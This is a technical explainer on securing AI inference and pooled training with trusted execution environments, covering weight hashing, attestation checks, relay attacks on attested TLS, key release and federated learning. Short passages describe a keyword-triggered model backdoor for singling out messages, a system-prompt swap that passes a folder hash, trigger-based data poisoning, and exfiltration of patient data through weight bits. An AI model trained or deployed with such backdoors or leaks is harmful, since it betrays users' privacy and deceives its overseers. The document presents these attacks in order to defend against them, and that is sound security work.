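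Even a complete measurement would have been of limited use to outsiders, because they could not rebuild WhatsApp's images. The auditors thought a single engineer could have secretly made a change that nobody, including Meta's security staff, was likely to notice. Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each binary comes from. In April 2026, Trail of Bits still considered full reproducibility a challenge, and Lilly's experiment is a step towards achieving it.

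### Hashing weights and configuration

Model weights are usually too large for the measured image, so the VM loads them afterwards. The measured software should hash the weights as it loads them and either compare the result with an approved value or add it to the data the chip signs. It should do the same for everything else that affects the model's answers, including the tokenizer, system prompt, number format, sampling settings and list of allowed tools.

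The hash must cover file names as well as contents. WhatsApp's system hashed each file in a folder, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name and hashed the resulting list, but left out the names. Suppose the hospital's reviewers approve the first folder below, and the company then loads the second.

| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Approved folder | a_unused.txt: "Add the patient's name" | prompt.txt: "Describe the scan" |
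| Folder loaded later | prompt.txt: "Add the patient's name" | z_unused.txt: "Describe the scan" |

Both folders contain the same two texts in the same order, so they have the same hash, even though the model now receives a different instruction. Trail of Bits recommended packing each folder, including the file names, into a single archive and hashing the archive together with a label for its purpose. Meta had not made the change when the audit ended. It answered that these files cannot introduce code and that its review procedures make the attack harder.

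Joining pieces without marking where each one ends causes a similar problem, because "ab" followed by "c" looks the same as "a" followed by "bc". Arko and Asad avoid it by recording the length of each piece. They also arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets a company prove that it used a particular library without revealing the others. A tree also lets the program check a large weights file in chunks while it loads.

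WhatsApp's system originally stored model weights in a file format that can contain executable code. The hash would have covered any such code, but reviewers could easily have missed it. Formats that hold only numbers avoid this problem, but nobody can read weights the way they read source code. Trail of Bits describes how an insider could train a model to give unusually long answers whenever a message contains certain keywords, then pick out those messages by the size of the encrypted reply. A hash would prove that every user got the same model, but it would not reveal what the model does.

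Publishing the hash of secret weights is safe, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. A short instruction is easier to guess, so the company should hash it together with random data, as in the commitments described earlier, and give that data only to its auditors.

### Publishing measurements where everyone can see them

A transparency log discourages the company from preparing a special version for one hospital, but only if nobody can rewrite the log without being noticed. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that well-designed logs store their entries in a hash tree and provide inclusion proofs, which show that an entry is in the log, and consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Independent witnesses also have to compare what they receive, or the log's operator could show different versions of the log to different people.

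WhatsApp's log is simpler. The internet company Cloudflare signs and timestamps a list of hashes for each period, but when Trail of Bits examined the log, nothing linked each list to the one before it. If Cloudflare and Meta conspired, they could rewrite an old list and show the new version to anyone who had not saved the original. The auditors suggested hashing each new entry together with the previous hash, as measured boot does, so that two people who agree on the latest hash would also agree on the whole history. Meta replied that an attack would require two separate companies to conspire. Its white paper, updated in October 2026, still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party".

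A log protects users only if their software checks it properly. The auditors found that the WhatsApp app did not check which log an entry came from, so it would have accepted an image that appeared only in an unmonitored test log. Inside the VM, the service produced an error message when a check on the weights or prompts failed, but started anyway. Entries also never expired, so an insider could have brought back an old image with a known flaw. Meta fixed all three problems. Entries for the base image now expire after weeks and those for models after months, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn entries every three hours.

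### Why the same image can give different answers

Rebuilding the environment does not guarantee the same output, because GPUs round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a GPU keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four copies of 0.4 to get the score for the word "clear". If it starts from 100, each step gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and 100 + 1.6 rounds to 102. If the word "tumour" has a score of 101, the model picks "tumour" in the first case and "clear" in the second.

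Serving programs change the order for reasons the user never sees. They may split a sum differently when more requests arrive at once, or when the number or type of GPUs changes. Some programs also time several versions of a kernel at start-up and keep the fastest, so two identical servers can end up using different versions. Saving that choice and hashing it with the configuration removes this source of variation. WhatsApp's log, for example, includes the hash of a cache of GPU kernels.

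Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, set to always pick the most likely token, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then eight diverged from the rest. The researchers traced the variation to changes in the number of requests the server processed together. After they rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new kernels increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42.

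That method makes results repeatable on one server, but another type of GPU may still round differently. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of arithmetic on all supported hardware, for both inference and training. A fixed order matters more in training, because each step starts from the previous step's weights and small differences build up. If two providers disagree about a training run, Verde's referee finds the first point where their records differ and repeats a single operation. FlashProve and Sable avoid rounding differences by using integers, which add up to the same sum in any order.

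An auditor can also tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) reruns the model with the provider's random seed and scores how much the provider's answer differs from the rerun. In its tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had secretly compressed the model to 4-bit numbers. The provider can keep its fast serving software unchanged, but the auditor gets a statistical judgement instead of an exact match.

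### When an attested record can replace a rerun

The company can have the TEE sign a record of a computation instead of making the computation repeatable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Each record links the hash of the original application, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. If an applicant appeals, an independent board can check that the agency used the model it had declared and did not alter the score afterwards.

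This kind of record shows what happened on a particular occasion better than a rerun does. A rerun might give a different score, and the board could not tell whether the agency had cheated or the GPU had rounded differently. The record also works when the checker is not allowed to see the inputs, as with patient records, or when a repeat would be too expensive, as with a large training run. It depends on a sound TEE and a complete measurement. In Bicakci's design, the software that cleans up the application runs outside the TEE, so an auditor should repeat that step, which is deterministic and takes little compute.

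An attested record of one run cannot show whether the result is typical. Suppose the model company's tumour detector gives different results from run to run, and each run has a one in ten chance of finding at least 94 of the 100 tumours. If the company runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. It can then publish the record of its best run, and every statement in that record will be true. To prevent this, the auditor can choose the random seed, or require the TEE to log the start of each run before anyone knows the result. Measuring how much the results vary still requires several runs with different seeds.

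A rerun is also necessary when the auditor doesn't trust the TEE, and it should then run on hardware that the other party does not control. For a long training run, TEEs and reruns work well together. The TEE records a hash of the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor reruns only a few intervals chosen at random. The reruns will match exactly only if the developer fixed the order of arithmetic before training began.

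## Checking an attestation before releasing keys

The model company has published the measurements of its serving software, and the hospital's reviewers have reproduced them. The hospital still holds the key to its patient records, and the company holds the key to its weights. Before either sends its key to the rented server, it has to confirm that the server is running the published software in a genuine TEE.

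### The verifier's checks

The verifier should work through these checks in order and stop at the first failure.

| Check | What the verifier does | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Follows the signatures up to the chip maker's root key and looks up each certificate in the maker's revocation lists | A report from a computer with no TEE, or one signed with a key that the maker knows to be stolen |
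| Firmware version | Compares it with the lowest version it accepts | Firmware with a known flaw |
| Debug mode | Confirms that it is off | A VM whose memory the host can read |
| Measurement | Compares every measured value with the published one | Altered software or settings |
| Nonce | Looks for the random number it has just sent | An old report |
| Public key | Hashes the key it received and compares the result with the report | An operator who has substituted its own key |
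| GPU | Confirms that the GPU report came through the VM it has just checked and that confidential mode is on | An unprotected GPU, or a report borrowed from another computer |

The verifier checks the certificates first because all the later checks rely on fields of the report, and anyone can write anything in an unsigned report.

Some of the expected values are hard to obtain. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's evaluation of TDX machines with H100 GPUs on Google's cloud, describes separate measurements for the TDX module, the VM's first firmware and the software that loads after it. At the time, Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module and compare the result, and Google did not publish the firmware's source code, so customers had to take both values on trust.

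Intel also runs a service that checks TDX reports and returns a signed verdict. This saves work but adds another party to trust. CENSUS found a bug during its tests and reported it to Intel. CENSUS advises customers to verify the signature on the verdict and compare the verdict's contents with the original report.

Verifiers can have serious bugs too. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) lists two that vendors disclosed in August 2026. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in confidential VMs, could accept an AMD report even if the field for the nonce and public key was empty. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, generated policies that failed to detect when some software images were swapped for others. A builder can look for such bugs by corrupting a valid report one field at a time and checking that the verifier rejects every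 altered version. The builder has to re-sign each altered report with a test key, because otherwise the signature check would reject them all and hide any fault in the later checks.

### Why no secret may be loaded earlier

The operator supplies the disk image that the VM starts from. If the company put its model key in that image, the operator could copy the key without starting a TEE. If the company sent the key after the VM started but before checking the report, the recipient might be an altered program or an ordinary computer. The company can't take back a key once it has sent it, so it has to withhold all secrets until every check has passed.

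A company with many servers can automate this with a key broker, a program that stores keys and releases each one only to software that meets a policy. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a broker for a company that licenses its model to a customer. The customer stores the encrypted weights, and the broker, which runs in a confidential VM, holds the key. If the customer starts a different program, or the approved program with different options, the broker withholds the key and the customer can't decrypt the weights.

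One VM can run many containers, which are separately packaged programs. The VM's launch measurement doesn't cover containers that start later, so every container in the VM would present the same measurement and could request the others' keys. The management software tracks which container is which, but the operator controls that software. Confidential AI therefore needed to give each container an identity that the signed report would include.

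A VM can also create its own disk key and seal it with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found on many motherboards. The VM can then recover the key only if it starts with the same measured software. CENSUS notes that this works without a network connection, whereas a VM that cannot reach its broker cannot start work. However, nobody outside the VM can withdraw a sealed key. The hospital and the model company may need to cut off a server quickly, so they should use a broker.

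### One exchange, from challenge to decrypted model

Suppose the model company is about to release the key to its weights. The numbers below are toy values. The hash joins the digits of its inputs and keeps the remainder after division by 97, as in the measured-boot example.

| Message | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Company to VM | Nonce 5831 |
| 2. VM to company | Public key 417, the chip maker's certificates and a signed report: firmware version 12, debug off, measurement 95, report data 68 |
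| 3. VM to company, over an encrypted connection | GPU report: approved firmware, confidential mode on |
| 4. Company to VM, over the same connection | The model key |
| 5. Cloud storage to VM | The encrypted model file |

Report data is a field that the VM fills in before the hardware signs the report. Here it contains the hash of the nonce and the public key, and 5831417 leaves a remainder of 68. The company does the same calculation and gets the same result. It also confirms that 12 is an acceptable firmware version and that 95 is the published measurement for the system with logging off. (A VM with logging on would have reported 96.)

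The company then opens the encrypted connection and continues only if the other end proves it holds the private key matching 417. After the GPU passes its check, the company sends the model key. The VM decrypts the file and compares the hash of the weights with the approved value before loading them.

Suppose the operator intercepts the second message and replaces the public key with its own, 529. It can't change the report without invalidating the signature, so the certificates, firmware version, debug setting, measurement and nonce are all still correct. But 5831529 leaves a remainder of 83, and the report contains 68, so the company must reject the message. A verifier that skipped this comparison would open an encrypted connection to the operator and send it the model key.

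### Tying the GPU to the VM

The GPU's report is signed by a different company with a different key, and it doesn't identify the VM that is using the GPU. On Google's cloud in 2025, Intel's service for checking both reports together did not work, so CENSUS linked them by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash into its TDX report.
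2. The client checks the TDX report and opens an encrypted connection, on which it accepts only that certificate.
3. Software in the VM confirms that the GPU is ready, that confidential mode is on and that development mode is off. It then requests the GPU's report using a new nonce.
4. The VM returns a signed token with the result. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's attestation service and applies its own policy.
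5. The client uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate links the two reports, so the client knows that the GPU token came from the VM whose TDX report it has checked. The client still relies on the software in that VM to have attested the VM's own GPU rather than one in another computer.

That software includes NVIDIA's driver, which the GPU's report doesn't cover. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the keys that protect traffic between the VM and the GPU, so the VM's own measurement must cover the driver. Driver version 565 crashed the VM in these tests, while the deployment guide specified version 550. A company that updates its driver therefore has to test the new version, publish a new measurement and get its customers to accept it.

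### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A report can pass the certificate, firmware and measurement checks and still come from a different machine than the one on the other end of the connection. If a service adds only the nonce to its report, an attacker can exploit this with a relay attack. The attacker answers the hospital's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine TEE and passes back the valid report. The hospital accepts the report and encrypts its records for the attacker.

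The public-key check prevents a relay attack only if the TEE's private key stays secret. An attacker who has the private key can forward the genuine report, including the public key, and then complete the connection in the TEE's place.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) sorts such attacks by whether the attacker needs a live TEE that the client's policy accepts or a copy of the secret, such as a private key, that lets an accepted TEE receive data.

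Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led the work on how this affects attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. In the products Sardar examined, the server sends the report during the handshake, the opening messages in which the two sides agree on keys. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tested seven choices of what to put into the report data.

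| Contents of the report data | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's private AI service |
| A separate attestation nonce | |
| An "early exporter", a value calculated from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
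| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A proposed internet standard, since withdrawn |

They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Roughly, they tested whether a client accepting a report always holds the same session secret that the TEE held when it produced the report. None of the seven choices prevented relay attacks.

A Diffie–Hellman exchange with p = 23 and g = 5 shows how the condition fails. The hospital picks the secret 6 and sends 8. The attacker picks 3 and sends 10 to both sides. The TEE picks 15 and sends 19. The hospital and the attacker then share the key 6, while the attacker and the TEE share the key 5. The attacker can decrypt and read each message from the hospital, then re-encrypt it for the TEE. If the report covered the TEE's session key, the hospital would compare 5 with its own key, 6, and end the connection.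 None of the seven choices includes a secret that the two sides share.

### How serious the flaw is

The vulnerability in Cocos AI, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's response by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, accepts the finding but points out that an attacker would first have to extract the private key from the TEE. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it before the handshake timed out. Anyone who could read a TEE's memory that quickly could probably also read the hospital's records there.

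The key can leak in easier ways, though. A bug in the program might expose it, or the company might install the key from outside and keep a copy. The key might also be predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success. A program that used such numbers to create its key would still get a valid report, because the hardware signs any report data it receives without checking how the program made the key.

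SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented the work as evidence of a possible flaw in confidential computing. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects that the researchers broke one way of attaching a report to a connection, not the hardware or remote attestation in general. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but it is right on this point. A builder can fix the problem by changing the protocol, which is far easier than replacing the memory encryption in a processor.

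### What vendors and the IETF have done

Sardar's team first notified a vendor in October 2025. By September 2026 the affected projects had responded as follows.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February; version 0.9.0 ties the report to the connection |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived in July |
| Contrast | Published a security advisory in July |
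| Privasys | Published advisories and moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
| Meta | Added an attestation nonce and the public key to its specification |

Sardar and colleagues still list Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues say this was because the audit did not use formal methods.

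Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes a method for the system's new version. The method is based on exported authenticators, an existing extension of TLS. The client and server first set up an ordinary encrypted connection. The client then asks for evidence, and the server's answer includes a check value calculated from that connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the server, each with different secrets, so an answer from one fails on the other.

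With this method, the connection opens before attestation finishes, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that the first application data could flow too early. The program must therefore withhold all secrets until the check succeeds, and a builder should test that it still withholds them when the evidence is late, missing or wrong.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standard, set up a working group on this problem in October 2025. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on use cases and security goals. Two competing proposals, one for attestation during the handshake and one for afterwards, were still individual drafts. Sardar is an author of the second, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, so he has a stake in the outcome, although he has published his ProVerif models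 for others to check. A company building a service now must choose a method before there is a standard. It should attest after the handshake and keep that part of its software easy to replace.

### Checking who owns the machine

A properly bound connection can still lead to a genuine TEE that an attacker physically controls. If the attacker has used a memory-bus device to extract the chip's signing key, reports signed with that key will pass all the checks described so far. Several newer methods therefore add a statement about who owns or runs the machine.

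*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a check that works with several makers' chips. Every current server TEE has an identifier unique to its processor. The organisation that runs the machines records each identifier in a certificate and signs it. After the usual checks, the verifier compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the certificate. An attacker's own chip has no such certificate, and the attacker can't use another chip's certificate because the identifiers would differ.

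The comparison added 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. The organisation certifies the identifier instead of the chip's signing key because signing keys change with firmware updates. It can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

On AMD chips, Sakurai reads the chip's identifier from the report itself, where an attacker with a stolen signing key could write any number. The protection therefore depends on the verifier also confirming that AMD certified the signing key for that same chip.

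| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Intended for cloud providers only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential VMs | Takes about 300 ms with a virtual TPM or 550 ms with a physical one |
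| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations | Machines in its registry | Members must witness the machine and vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | A prototype, tested on Arm only in an emulator |

With VLEK, a chip signs its reports with a key that AMD created for a particular cloud provider, so the signature identifies the provider. In Intel's method, which resembles TEE Anchor, the owner signs an identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate for the chip. In Data Center Execution Assurance, the TEE's report authenticates a key in the TPM, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM as its own. This method therefore also depends on the TPM being secure, and Sakurai points out that researchers have extracted TPM keys without physical access.

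Only Proof of Cloud has outsiders confirm where a machine is located. The other methods show that an organisation has claimed a chip. If the organisation sells the machine and forgets to revoke the certificate, the buyer's attestation reports will still pass.

These methods restore protection against outsiders who own a broken chip. In the earlier example of a stolen attestation key, the hospital would notice that the cloud company had never certified the chip the key came from.

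In return, the hospital must again trust the operator, which decides which chips to certify and controls access to the building. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on cloud security, describes how a dishonest provider with a single broken machine could extract secrets from a chosen customer's VM. The provider chooses where each job runs, so it can send the VM to that machine. An ownership check would pass because the machine belongs to the provider.

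The hospital can accept this if it mainly fears outsiders and hacked administrator accounts. Ownership checks don't protect users from an AI company that runs its own servers, and they don't help a state that inspects a rival's data centre.

Sakurai argues that an ownership check also mitigates relay attacks, because a private key should leak only through physical access. The argument assumes that the program has no bugs and the chip has no undiscovered flaws. Sardar's examples of poor random numbers and faulty code show why a builder should also fix the connection.

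### Keeping the policy current

The owner of a secret should decide which versions may receive it. The chip maker publishes the versions that fix known flaws, and the model company publishes the measurements of its releases, but either might prefer to keep an old version in use longer than the hospital would like. Miladinovic and colleagues explain that each client in Cocos AI's system has its own policy file, which lists the measurements and minimum firmware versions the client accepts.

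Every update changes a measurement, so the hospital has to keep revising the values it accepts. The company first publishes the new value. The hospital reviews the release, accepts both values while the company updates its servers, and then deletes the old one. Deleting it too early would stop the service, but if the hospital never deleted it, the operator could restart an old release with a known flaw. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* observes that hardware to record measurements is everywhere, but the infrastructure to check them is missing.

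When researchers break a platform, the hospital should act in this order:

1. Tell the broker to stop releasing keys to the affected machines.
2. Shut down the VMs that already hold keys. Changing the policy has no effect on a key that is already in a VM's memory.
3. Use the broker's log to find which keys went to those machines, replace them and re-encrypt the data, which protects only copies made from then on.
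4. Set a new rule before resuming.

The new rule depends on what broke.

| What broke | New rule |
|---|---|
| Firmware that the maker has fixed, as with Fabricked | Require the fixed version |
| The reported version number, as on AMD's Milan | Refuse that processor model if the operator is a possible adversary |
| Memory encryption, as with TEE.fail and DDRop | Accept only machines certified by an organisation whose physical security the hospital trusts |
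| One chip's signing key | Refuse that chip's identifier and ask the maker to revoke the key |

The hospital should decide in advance who may order a shutdown and how radiologists will read scans while the model is unavailable. Otherwise, the staff on duty may keep a broken system running because they have nothing to replace it with.

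## Training on data pooled from owners who do not trust each other

In pooled training, each owner must make the same checks before key release as for a private service, and must guard against the other owners as well as the operator. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to train a tumour detector on their combined scans in a cloud company's TEE. Any of them might try to read the others' records, or contribute worthless scans and take the model anyway.

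### One run, from agreement to result

1. The hospitals agree on the training program, its settings, the list of participants and the output, for example the final weights and one accuracy figure. Each hospital rebuilds the program and gets the same measurement.
2. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key, uploads them and publishes a hash of the scans joined with random data.
3. The operator starts the program. Each hospital checks an attestation report that covers the program, the settings, the participants and all three hashes.
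4. Each hospital sends its key over its own encrypted connection. Training starts only when the TEE has all three keys.
5. The program decrypts the scans, compares them with the hashes and trains the model. It encrypts every checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, before storing it outside the TEE.
6. The program sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and deletes the keys.

In step 4, the hospitals can follow the earlier advice and send the scans instead of a key, although the GPUs may then have to wait for the data.

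| Step | How someone could cheat | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | A hospital proposes code with a hidden leak | The other hospitals' review |
| 2. Upload | A hospital supplies false scans | Nothing in the hardware; the hash only prevents later changes |
| 3. Start | The operator loads another program or changes the participants | The attestation report |
| 4. Key release | The operator poses as the TEE | A connection tied to the report |
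| 5. Training | The operator reads memory or repeats the run with different data | Memory protection, while it holds; keys that work for one run only |
| 6. Output | A recipient extracts records from the model | Differential privacy |

Repeated runs create a privacy risk that is easy to overlook. If B's key worked for any run of the approved program, the operator could train once with B's scans and once without them, then compare the two models to learn about B's patients.

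ITX, an early system for AI chips, had a defence against this. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a set of security extensions for a Graphcore chip. The attestation report identifies every participant, and the chip combines random numbers from all of them to derive the keys for checkpoints and the final model, so nobody can resume an old run unless every participant agrees.

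ITX did not need a TEE on the CPU, because the chip itself decrypted the program and the data. Training the largest of three image models took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. The overhead for the smallest model was 58%, but this was mostly one-time setup that would matter little in a run lasting days. The prototype supported only one chip and never became a product, but the procedure above largely follows its design.

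### Sending updates instead of records

In federated learning, the scans stay in the hospitals. A central server, the aggregator, sends a model to each hospital, which trains it on its own scans and returns an update listing the change to each weight. The aggregator averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

An update can reveal the data behind it. Suppose a very small model predicts a patient's risk as

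risk = w₁ × age + w₂ × tumour size + b

and hospital B trains it on one patient, aged 62 with a 14 mm tumour. The usual training rule changes w₁ and w₂ in proportion to the prediction error times the matching input, and b in proportion to the error alone. If the error is 0.5, the update is proportional to

(0.5 × 62, 0.5 × 14, 0.5) = (31, 7, 0.5)

The aggregator can divide the first two numbers by the third to get 62 and 14. Training on many patients mixes their values, but an update to a large model contains millions of numbers, which gives an attacker much more information. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, warn that a dishonest service provider could learn a great deal about individual participants from updates it receives separately.

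A TEE at the aggregator can receive encrypted updates, add them up and release only the average. Multi-party computation can also hide individual updates, but neither protects a participant if the operator invents the others. If hospitals A and C are fake and send only zeros, hospital B's update is three times the average. Three hospitals can prevent this by checking the participant list, but a service with millions of phones has no such list and must add noise to the result.

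| | All records in one TEE | Federated learning | Federated learning with TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves a hospital | Encrypted scans | Updates | Encrypted updates |
| What the operator can read | The agreed output | Every update | The agreed output |
| What an attacker gets by breaking the central TEE | All the scans | There is no TEE to break | The updates |
| Can a hospital skip a training step unnoticed? | No | Yes | No, if a TEE at the hospital records each step |

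The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) favours the first arrangement because it is simpler and avoids federated learning's loss of model quality. That loss can be small. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic transactions and a different mix of fraud. Banks training alone had an average F1 score of 0.643, compared with 0.903 for federated learning and 0.925 for pooling all the data. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of fraud caught, and has a maximum of 1. Most of the gain over training alone came from detecting types of fraud that a bank had not seen in its own data.

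The choice therefore depends mainly on how much the owners would lose if the TEE failed. The three hospitals can reasonably pool their scans with a cloud company that guards its buildings. If the law requires records to stay on site, or the owners do not trust the operator, they should use federated learning with TEEs, because an attacker who breaks into the aggregator gets model updates instead of complete scans.

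### Checking what each participant did

*Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* (Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2024) puts TEEs at both the aggregator and the participants, such as hospitals. The TEE at a hospital prevents the hospital itself from copying the model or skipping an agreed data-cleaning step. Each hospital commits to a hash of its dataset before training. The aggregator and the hospitals check one another's attestation reports whenever they connect.

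Mutual checking is circular because each side's measurement would have to include the other's. To avoid this, the aggregator's report includes its acceptance policy, but the hospitals' reports leave theirs out. In an early test with small images, protection reduced training throughput by 5%. Checking the dataset against its hash slowed disk reads by up to 40%, but training spends most of its time on computation.

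Each TEE obtains a report containing its public key when it starts up, and the other side checks that report during the TLS handshake. This connection method is a poor one to copy, because putting only the public key in the report is one of the designs that Sardar's team found open to relay attacks.

The 2024 article also stated that a TEE's integrity survives side-channel attacks. Some of the same researchers have since argued that it may not, because a hospital that extracts a connection key from its own TEE can pose as that TEE and send any update it likes. Their newer system, described in *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024), therefore doesn't rely on secrets in the TEE's memory. It runs each training step in an "exclave", an environment that protects code and data from changes but does not hide them. Only the signing key, which a separate security processor holds, has to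 stay secret.

Each exclave signs a record with hashes of its input, its code and its output. An auditor then checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If hospital B skips the step that adds noise to its update, the records will show its training output going straight to the aggregator. The auditor can check five claims:

- every participant ran the approved code;
- nobody changed the data between steps;
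- every update received its noise, and the aggregator left none out;
- no dataset changed after training began;
- each dataset went through the agreed cleaning program.

VerifiableFL reduced throughput by 5 to 11% on six small models, compared with 1 to 7% for ordinary confidential VMs. An auditor needed 19 seconds to check the records of 100 participants over 1,000 rounds.

The hardware is less convincing than the design. Real exclaves need a firmware change that only AMD can make, so the prototype imitates them with a virtual TPM. Some of the tests ran on AMD's Milan processors, and Shen and Qin later extracted the seed for that generation's signing keys using software alone. A hospital with its own Milan server could therefore forge its records. Placing TEEs with the participants has this weakness in general, because each participant houses the TEE that is supposed to constrain it.

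### Poisoned data and code that leaks

Suppose hospital C adds a small white square to 500 scans with tumours and labels them "clear". The model may learn to call any scan with a white square clear. Every check passes, because the TEE has run the right program on the data that C committed to. The commitment only prevents C from adjusting its attack after seeing how training is going. Guo and colleagues exclude data poisoning that happens before training from VerifiableFL's goals.

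The agreed program can look for suspicious contributions. If the hospitals' updates to one weight are 0.4, 0.5 and 30, their average is 10.3 but their median is 0.5, so using the median removes most of C's influence. Such methods generally work only if most of the hospitals are honest. They can also discard useful information from a hospital whose patients are different, and they may miss an attack that produces normal-looking updates. The hospitals should also agree by contract that an auditor may inspect the original scans if the model misbehaves. The hash lets the auditor confirm that C has handed over the scans it used for training.

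Code that leaks data is hard to spot because it can hide the data in the model file the hospitals agreed to receive. A malicious training program could overwrite the last bit of every weight with patient data, which would hardly affect the model's accuracy. A detector with 25 million weights could hold 25 million bits this way, or about 3 MB, enough for 10,000 records of 300 bytes each. To prevent this, each hospital's reviewers have to read all the code that can change the weights, including the libraries.

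### Limiting what the model remembers

Honest code can also produce a model that memorises records, especially unusual ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) separates the question of how a computation runs from the question of what it computes. A TEE protects the first, and differential privacy limits what the result reveals. A training procedure M is differentially private if

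Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible models. The privacy parameter ε limits how much that record can change the probabilities. The second parameter, δ, is a very small allowance for exceptions.

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If training without a patient's scan would produce a certain kind of model 10% of the time, training with the scan can produce it at most 27% of the time, ignoring δ. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient took part can become at most 2.72 / 3.72 = 73% sure after studying the model. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the limit on the attacker's certainty rises above 99.99%.

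The program does this by limiting how much each record can influence a training step and then adding random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, and Roth and colleagues measured the reduction after 100 rounds with the five simulated banks.

| Privacy parameter | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.920 |
| ε = 50 | 0.889 |
| ε = 10 | 0.879 |
| ε = 1 | 0.791 |

At ε = 10, the formula would allow an attacker to become almost certain, so it doesn't support Roth and colleagues' description of the guarantee as strong, though real attacks may achieve much less. The guarantee is meaningful at ε = 1, and the shared model still scored well above the 0.643 that banks scored when training alone, although that figure comes from a separate, shorter experiment.

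The hospitals also need to decide what counts as one record. The banks' guarantee covers a single transaction, not a customer. If a patient contributes five scans and ε is 1 for each scan, the guarantee for the patient is ε = 5, which means the patient's data can change the probability of any training result by a factor of up to 148.

A TEE at the aggregator can reduce the accuracy lost to noise. Suppose 100 participants don't trust the aggregator, so each adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its own update. The total noise then has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. If they trust a TEE to add the noise after summing the updates, a standard deviation of 1 is enough.

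### Google's keyboard models

The noise protects people only if the operator can't repeat the computation. Averaging 100 results, each with fresh noise, would cut the noise to a tenth. An operator could also restore the system to an earlier state, erasing its record of having already released a result. Google's confidential federated computations, the design by Eichner and colleagues, guard against both.

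A phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service running in TEEs gives the decryption key only to those programs. The service also records how much of the privacy allowance each program has used (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). It keeps this record in the same database as the keys, so an operator who wipes the record to reset the allowance also destroys the keys.

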